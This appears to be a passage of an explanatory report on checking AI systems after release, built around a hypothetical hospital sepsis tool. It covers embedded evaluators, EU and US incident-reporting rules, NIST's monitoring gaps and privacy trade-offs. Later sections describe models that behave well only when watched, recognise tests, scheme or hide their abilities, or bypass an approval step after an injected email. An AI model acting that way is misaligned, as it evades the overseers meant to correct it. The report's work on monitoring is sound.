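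A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the restrictions that came with that access. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

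### Who pays, who gets in and who is qualified

An audit firm that gives its client a failing result may lose the contract. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from the consulting company Accenture would work inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, developers could pay into a common fund that chooses the reviewer, so no developer could punish an unwelcome finding by hiring someone else.

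Companies normally pay for their own financial audits, but the law restricts an auditor's other ties to the client, and in many countries a public body inspects the auditors. AI evaluators have no comparable supervisor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, although her firm sells accredited assessments and would profit if they were required.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise in testing advanced models and holding no equity in the company. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and can publish without a veto.

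A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law.

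The October review is some evidence against the first charge, since METR published criticism that Anthropic would not have welcomed. The other two charges are harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop it from releasing a model, and six people cannot follow everything that happens in a large company.

The remaining difficulty is a lack of standards. Anthropic acknowledges that none exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about the state of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model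 would undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

This objection barely applies to the sepsis tool, because any competent statistician with the hospital's records can check whether it caught 80 of every 100 cases before treatment. It applies much more strongly to a claim that catastrophic risk is low, because two honest auditors could demand quite different evidence for that claim. Cotra wants developers to publish their evidence so that many experts can argue over it and standards can develop. That would help, but it conflicts with the redactions in METR's November assessment.

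### Monitoring and reporting duties in the EU

Outside review is mostly voluntary for AI developers, but the law imposes some duties after release. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. This is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Much of the data has to come from deployers, so the sepsis tool's developer needs a contract under which hospitals send it confirmed diagnoses and treatment times. Article 72 does not set a sample size or a minimum frequency for this monitoring.

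Article 73 covers serious incidents, including a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened as soon as it has established a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after learning of the incident in most cases, ten days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach. It may send an incomplete report first. While it investigates, it must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

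Medical devices already have a reporting system, so Article 73 of the AI Act applies to them only for breaches of fundamental rights. If the sepsis tool contributes to a death, the developer must report the death under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. If the tool systematically fails patients from one ethnic group, the developer may also have to report this under the AI Act.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these duties in practice. It moves the start date of the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and of those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Formally, the package delays the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and leaves the dates of Articles 72 and 73 unchanged. But those articles bind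 only developers of high-risk systems, so they have little effect until that chapter applies. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in essence the most capable models, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

### US rules and a voluntary accord

The United States has no general, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, and no general rule requiring deployers to monitor their systems. Particular laws cover some cases. The FDA requires reports about medical devices. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

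For the leading developers, the federal government relies on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The original text had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that followed in December:

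| Voluntary deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

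Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the second commitment by signing a contract on December 31. The audit's value will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish, and on whether the company can dismiss the auditor.

### A missed warning

Suppose that on a Friday evening an update to the hospital's records software changes the unit for lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood of patients with severe sepsis. The laboratory's results switch from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, so the numbers are about a ninth of what they were. The sepsis tool is still set up for the old unit, so when a dangerous value of 36 arrives as 4, the tool classifies it as normal.

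On Saturday a 71-year-old woman develops sepsis. The tool gives no warning, staff start antibiotics nine hours later than they could have, and she dies on Monday. The input monitor had detected the change on Friday night, but its alarm went to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. A nurse remembers the reassuring score on the screen and files an internal report. On Tuesday the doctor responsible for the tool finds the error in the log and withdraws the tool from every ward.

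Without that nurse, the hospital might never have connected the death with the tool, because nobody sees a warning that fails to appear. Once it has made the connection, the reporting deadlines matter. They look like this if the tool counts as a medical device and the AI Act's rules for such devices apply:

| | Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The hospital | The developer first, then the authorities | Immediately |
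| EU | The developer | The national authority for medical devices | Within 10 days of learning of the death |
| US | The hospital | The FDA and the developer | Within 10 working days |
| US | The developer | The FDA | Within 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |

Several parties can take or order corrective action, each within limits. The hospital's doctor can switch the tool off but cannot change the model. The developer can add a check on units and warn its other customers. If the developer does too little, European authorities can restrict the product or have it withdrawn from the market, and the FDA can order a recall when serious harm or death is reasonably likely. An unplanned correction might count as a substantial modification under the AI Act.

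The company that makes the records software caused the problem, but it is not in the table. If its product is not a medical device, neither set of device rules requires it to report the death or warn other hospitals that installed the same update. The hospital has to call the company and rely on it to respond voluntarily, unless a contract requires it to respond.

This system is even less suited to slow failures. At the measured detection rate of 83.6 per cent, the tool misses about 66 of the 400 sepsis cases each quarter, and everyone knew this when they approved it. If the rate drifts down to 70 per cent, it misses 120. The 54 additional misses look the same as the expected ones, so no nurse has a particular event to report. EU device law partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in certain incidents or expected side effects if it could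 alter the balance of benefit and risk. A developer can do this only if hospitals count their missed cases and share the figures.

### What counts as an AI incident

Part of the difficulty is that people do not agree on what an AI incident is. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NSA and CISA are the US agencies for signals intelligence and critical infrastructure security, respectively. The document defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

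It is a control incident if the hospital's assistant has permission to propose laboratory tests but bypasses the approval step and orders them itself. If the assistant placed the order because an attacker hid it in a patient's email, NIST, NSA and CISA would not treat it as primarily a control incident, because the assistant followed somebody's instructions. The faulty lactate reading is not a control incident at all, since the tool processed the number it received as designed. The patient still died, so a hospital that recorded only control incidents would miss its worst event of the year.

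NIST took a broader view at its workshop in May, which covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's slides for the event, *AI Incident Management*, describe plans to update existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents to cover attacks on AI, and to recommend responses to misuse and malfunction. The recommendations would focus particularly on national security and public safety, so an error in one hospital's laboratory data is unlikely to be a high priority.

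The workshop report, IR 8621, came out in November. Participants discussed gaps in preparedness and response, and NIST used their views to list future work, including monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information, and helping model developers prepare for incidents. The lactate case involves most of these. The hospital had a monitor, but no one read it on weekends. The log survived only because someone had decided to keep it, and other hospitals with the same update had no way to learn of the death quickly.

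The hospital can look for such weaknesses without waiting for new guidance by running a drill, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend. It could base the drill on the test that uses a deliberately changed unit to check its monitor. If staff run that test on a Friday night, they can see whether anyone has phoned the doctor in charge by Saturday morning, and whether the doctor knows the developer's emergency number.

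## Which parts of verification in use remain unaddressed

When the unit for lactate changed, the hospital's monitor detected the change within hours, but nobody read the alarm. A weekend rota would have fixed that problem, while other problems of verification in use still lack a method that a hospital could buy or copy. The most detailed public list of both kinds of problem is NIST's report AI 800-4 of March 2026, in which Rao and colleagues collected what practitioners found missing or difficult.

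### How NIST collected the problems

Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers. They drafted categories of monitoring themselves, had three language models draft others from the papers' abstracts, and merged the results. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, with 33 federal officials, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by topic, along with excerpts from the papers, which by then numbered 87. The cut-off for papers was June 2025.

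The result was six categories, shown here with examples from the hospital:

- **Functionality.** Does the tool still warn of 80 in 100 sepsis cases in time?
- **Operational.** Do scores still arrive every 15 minutes?
- **Human factors.** Do nurses still read the explanations?
- **Security.** Can someone tamper with a score or misuse the assistant?
- **Compliance.** Does the tool still meet the law and the hospital's own rules?
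- **Large-scale impacts.** Are young nurses across the country losing the ability to recognise sepsis unaided?

Rao and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of difficulty. A *gap* is an area that researchers have neglected or barely explored, a *barrier* is a known obstacle to good monitoring, and an *open question* is one that nobody has settled, such as how often to monitor. Their tables list 14 gaps and 18 barriers. They acknowledge that the distinction between gaps and barriers is not always clear. For example, the report lists detecting deceptive behaviour by models as a barrier, while NIST's announcement, *New Report*, lists methods for detecting it as a gap.

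The report records views and does not measure how often any problem occurs. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors; participants could choose more than one role. A topic may have drawn many remarks because it interested the people in the room. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that research may have neglected human factors, which is plausible but hard to establish from such a sample.

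*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) searched records of AI incidents for signs that organisations had followed the relevant laws and frameworks. It found signs of continuous monitoring in only 9.4 per cent of incidents, while 57.5 per cent ended in some form of recall, suspension or removal, mostly as a reaction to the harm. The paper rated 77.1 per cent of incidents as non-compliant with Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which covers monitoring after release.

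These figures probably overstate the problem. The paper notes that a company may monitor its systems without leaving a public trace. Article 72 has little force yet, so a missing monitoring plan was seldom a breach. Incident records are also a skewed sample, because they leave out faults that monitoring catches early.

### Six categories and seven characteristics

The table below compares Rao and colleagues' categories with the seven characteristics in the AI RMF, a comparison they do not make themselves. The placements are judgements based on the two sets of definitions and do not come from NIST. "Main" means that a category covers most of a characteristic, and "part" means that it covers some of it.

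| Characteristic | Functionality | Operational | Human factors | Security | Compliance | Large-scale impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Main | Part | Part | – | – | – |
| Safe | Part | Part | Part | Part | – | – |
| Secure and resilient | – | Part | – | Main | – | – |
| Accountable and transparent | – | – | Part | – | Part | – |
| Explainable and interpretable | – | – | Part | – | – | – |
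| Privacy-enhanced | – | – | – | Part | Part | – |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Part | – | – | – | Part | Part |

Fairness, privacy, explainability and safety have no categories of their own, but the parts of safety are easier to place in the existing ones. For example, the alert for lost data belongs under operational monitoring, and the check that the tool never scores a newborn belongs under functionality.

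The report's codebook gives one or two typical quotations for each category, which allow a rough check of these placements. The quotations support placing privacy under compliance, where one participant asks about "disclosure avoidance", statisticians' term for protecting individuals in published data, but not under security, where both quotations concern models that scheme or hide their abilities. Explainability fits under human factors only because that category's definition contains the word "transparent". No quotation in the codebook mentions fairness, though in the body of the report a participant asks how to see whether certain groups suffer more of the harm.

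A hospital that built its monitoring plan from the six categories could therefore forget to compare results for women and men. Some organisations do monitor fairness, though. In their review of monitoring in live use, Naveed and colleagues list fairness within important groups among the properties that organisations track in a model's outputs. It would be safer for the hospital to start from its own requirements, one for each characteristic, and use the six categories to look for omissions such as running costs.

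### Gaps that access, money or a rule could close

Workshop participants often lacked a baseline for normal performance and a threshold at which a deviation triggers a review. The hospital has both because it wrote them down before the purchase. No standard can set them for everyone. One participant added that teams calculate their metrics differently for each use, which makes it hard to build a common monitoring platform.

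Since then, *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) has at least described the omission more precisely. It classifies the ways systems fall short of the EU AI Act, and one type covers developers who measure performance without setting an absolute standard for acceptance. A developer who reported only that version 2.2 of the sepsis tool beats version 2.1 would fall under this type, as would one whose threshold applied to the model and ignored the rest of the system. Another type covers thorough testing before release with no monitoring afterwards. The classification does not show how common these failings are. Requiring deployers to publish their thresholds before use would deal with much of the problem, at least for systems with a narrow purpose. For a general assistant, the hospital would have to set separate thresholds for tasks it can specify, such as answering questions about maximum doses.

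Information remains split between developers and deployers, mainly because sharing it is against their commercial interests and sometimes illegal. Participants mentioned trade secrets, the lack of any reward for reporting incidents, and customers who will not pay for monitoring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names three kinds of information used to monitor advanced models. For the hospital's assistant, a different organization holds each kind. The company that supplies the model knows where customers have integrated it, the company that built the assistant has the logs of what nurses ask, and the hospital knows what happened to the patients. If a nurse asks a chatbot on her own phone instead, the hospital has no log of the question.

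Since mid-2025, some developers have given outsiders access, as Anthropic did for METR and three research teams. But each arrangement covers one company and depends on its consent. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) still lists limited visibility as an obstacle, because a working system combines several models with outside data sources and other automated systems, whose origins may be unclear. It also cites commercial pressure to deploy quickly.

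In medicine, a shared registry would help. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), from an interdisciplinary workshop, calls for registries and long-term reviews of systems in use. Hospitals would run the monitoring platforms, regulators would set expectations, and developers would supply the technical interfaces. The hospital would need more than four years to collect the roughly 6,600 sepsis cases required to determine whether the tool works equally well for women and men. Seventeen hospitals of the same size could pool that many cases in a single quarter. But the pooled figure would be an average, so a hospital with unusual patients or records could still have a large gap between women and men.

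Money would also solve much of the ground-truth problem for the sepsis tool. If doctors have to read every file to confirm who had sepsis, one check takes about 450 hours, or roughly a quarter of a doctor's working year. A well-funded hospital can pay for that work or reduce it by careful sampling, but it still has to wait for diagnoses to become clear.

Deciding who must act on a finding requires no research. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another said it was unclear what would happen after a monitor found an anomaly. In the lactate case, the company that caused the error had no duty to act, and NIST still lists the division of such responsibilities as future work. Until there is a general rule, contracts can assign these responsibilities case by case. The hospital's contract with the records company could name someone to answer the phone at weekends and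 require the company to notify every customer within 24 hours of a serious error.

### Gaps that need new methods

Establishing ground truth remains a scientific problem when nobody can say what the right answer was, or when the system's action destroys the evidence. Two doctors may disagree on the best answer to a question put to the hospital's assistant, for example. If an agent that handles invoices blocks a payment it classifies as fraudulent and the supplier never complains, the company doesn't find out whether the payment was honest. Rao and colleagues cite research on ranking language models without ground truth, and since mid-2025 other researchers have improved AI judges and methods that estimate accuracy without labels. These methods all help under stated assumptions, but checking those assumptions still requires correct answers. Naveed and colleagues list validating such substitute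 measures as one of six directions for future work. They also found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from sources outside academic publishing and from vendors' claims.

Most monitoring misses effects on users over time because the system's own figures can stay the same while people change. Suppose nurses could recognise 60% of early sepsis cases without help, but only 45% after two years with the tool. The tool still misses about 66 of the 400 cases each quarter. If those cases are typical, nurses used to catch about 40 of them and now catch about 30. About ten more patients a quarter go without timely treatment, although the tool's sensitivity has not changed.

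Workshop participants used the term "interpretive drift" for part of this, the way people change their behaviour as they use a system, which is hard to measure. One participant said that pop-up surveys tend to reach only dissatisfied users, and another complained that organisations can take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual review of human research. Usage logs do not show what users intended or believed. The hospital could detect a loss of skill by testing nurses every six months on recorded cases without the tool. To link that loss to the tool, it would also need a comparison group of similar nurses who do not use it, and such groups disappear once most hospitals have adopted the technology. By then, the developer may also have replaced the model several times.

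Harm spread thinly across many users is hard to detect. If a chatbot has a million users, of whom 1,000 would ordinarily get a certain illness each year, advice that raises the risk by 2 per cent causes 20 more cases. No individual patient could tell that the chatbot was to blame. Chance alone can move the yearly count by about 60 in either direction, so even someone who knew of every case could not detect the effect. A study with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection would need about 15 million users and an exact figure for the ordinary rate.

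Incident databases cannot capture such harm, because they record events that somebody noticed. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal to collect many individual reports and look for patterns across them, but users have to know that they can report and think it worth the effort. One participant pointed to finance, where investigators have refined indicators of harm that other sectors lack. The incident guidance that US agencies published in October 2026 does not narrow this gap, because it concerns identifiable actions by agents.

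Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", as one participant put it. The hospital would lose nothing by using one, since it could hash the file, log every answer and keep the same version for years, which is more than it can do with a rented model. The problem is monitoring all the model's users. The sepsis tool's developer can warn every customer when it finds a fault, but the publisher of an open model does not know who runs a copy or how they have altered it, so it cannot warn them or count the resulting harm.

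One response, described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, is to embed identifiable patterns in a model's outputs so that investigators can trace the outputs to the model. This could work for people who have no reason to hide. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that hostile users may easily remove such patterns from text. A rule requiring the patterns could not ensure that they survive deliberate removal.

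If a model may behave differently when observed, the evidence gathered by observing it is in doubt. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that a model could cooperate under monitoring and pursue other aims when the risk of detection is low. Evaluators want to know how the model behaves when unobserved, but they can find out only by observing it. Hidden and randomly timed checks reduce this problem, provided the model cannot tell which tasks they cover.

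Since mid-2025, researchers have become better at measuring whether models recognise tests and at removing obvious clues. They have also found that a model's answers often give no sign of such recognition. Many developers now monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its reasoning informative, a trade-off called the "monitorability tax". Companies under competitive pressure may be reluctant to accept it. Even if they do, written reasoning can be wrong about the situation, as it was when Anthropic's model concluded that a real network was simulated.

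### Monitoring against privacy

Monitoring an AI system in use can conflict with privacy, because a hospital that records more about its system also records more about people. To find missed sepsis cases, doctors have to read the files of patients for whom the system gave no warning. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, the hospital has to store patients' ethnicity. To track effects over years, it has to keep data for that long. The conflict is sharpest with chatbots, because people tell them things that aren't recorded in any form or database. Software that searches for names and addresses will miss most of this. Rao and colleagues cite a study in which detectors of personal details mostly failed to flag sensitive content in sexually explicit conversations.

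The usual way to protect individuals is to publish only group summaries, but this also hides rare failures, which may be the most important ones. If the hospital suppresses every count below ten, and the tool misses sepsis in three pregnant women in one quarter, the report will omit those three cases. Rao and colleagues quote the designers of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations, who call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity.

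Another remedy is for the hospital to keep the records and send the developer only results. For example, it could report that the tool warned in time in 334 of 400 cases, with separate totals for women and men. That is enough to verify the reliability requirement if the developer trusts the hospital's count, but an engineer would have to see individual readings to find out why the tool missed the other 66. A sensible agreement would therefore provide counts by default and, when they reveal a fault, access to a small number of records, with names removed and every viewing logged. A patient may still be identifiable from the time of a blood test.

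Some monitoring systems run entirely inside the organisation that operates the AI and rely on its other safeguards for privacy. This gives staff the detail they need, but it excludes the outside reviewers who might distrust the organisation. Participants asked how to monitor a system in an "air-gapped" environment (with no connection to other networks). The hospital could let an auditor work on its premises and leave with only the totals, but the auditor would then have to convince readers who cannot check the work.

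None of these measures removes the conflict, so the hospital has to decide how much privacy to give up for each piece of evidence. As it did for other trade-offs, it can record the purpose, the data it needs and when it will delete them. Organisations seldom leave public evidence of doing this. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* found signs of a data-protection impact assessment, the formal analysis that EU law requires before risky uses of personal data, in only 0.4 per cent of incidents. The true share is surely higher, because companies rarely publish these assessments.

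### How much existing practice already covers

Much of this is arguably old work under a new name. Software engineers have monitored live systems for decades. By 2008 they were converging on "DevOps", which builds automated checks into the whole process of writing and running software, and "MLOps" later extended the idea to machine learning. Naveed and colleagues give TensorFlow Data Validation, which learns what a system's input data normally look like and flags anomalies, as an example of mature technology. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that relevant methods may exist in research that uses other terms.

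Regulated industries also have practices that AI companies lack. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has a framework for examining how banks use AI (OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", like the rest of the administration). Its 16 components include performance monitoring, testing, suppliers, documentation and independent challenge by internal auditors. One explicitly extends the model risk rules that banks already follow. Banks have long had to justify their credit models to examiners, so they already employ people who can question a threshold.

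The objection is largely right about the sepsis tool. Data checks, sequential tests, version control and medical-device reporting all predate the current generation of AI, and a hospital that used them well would catch most of the failures in this example. Ordinary software practice detected the change in the lactate unit, and only the response to it failed.

Verification in use is much weaker for language-model agents. Rao and colleagues judge that DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of the measurements that more advanced systems need. Naveed and colleagues divide a live system into five layers: data preparation, the model's outputs, the agent's planning and use of tools, the computers that run it, and the work in which people use the results. Most monitoring concentrates on the model's outputs, and none of their 94 sources covered the whole system. If an agent opened a patient's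 file without permission and then gave a correct final answer, a monitor that checked only the answer would record a success.

Established practice also gives bank examiners the authority to insist on seeing a threshold, a test or the name of the person responsible, which would close several of the gaps that need a rule. But examiners have no better method than anyone else for measuring how reliance on an assistant changes its users over five years. Outside banking and medicine, a company that offers a general chatbot to the public usually has no examiner.
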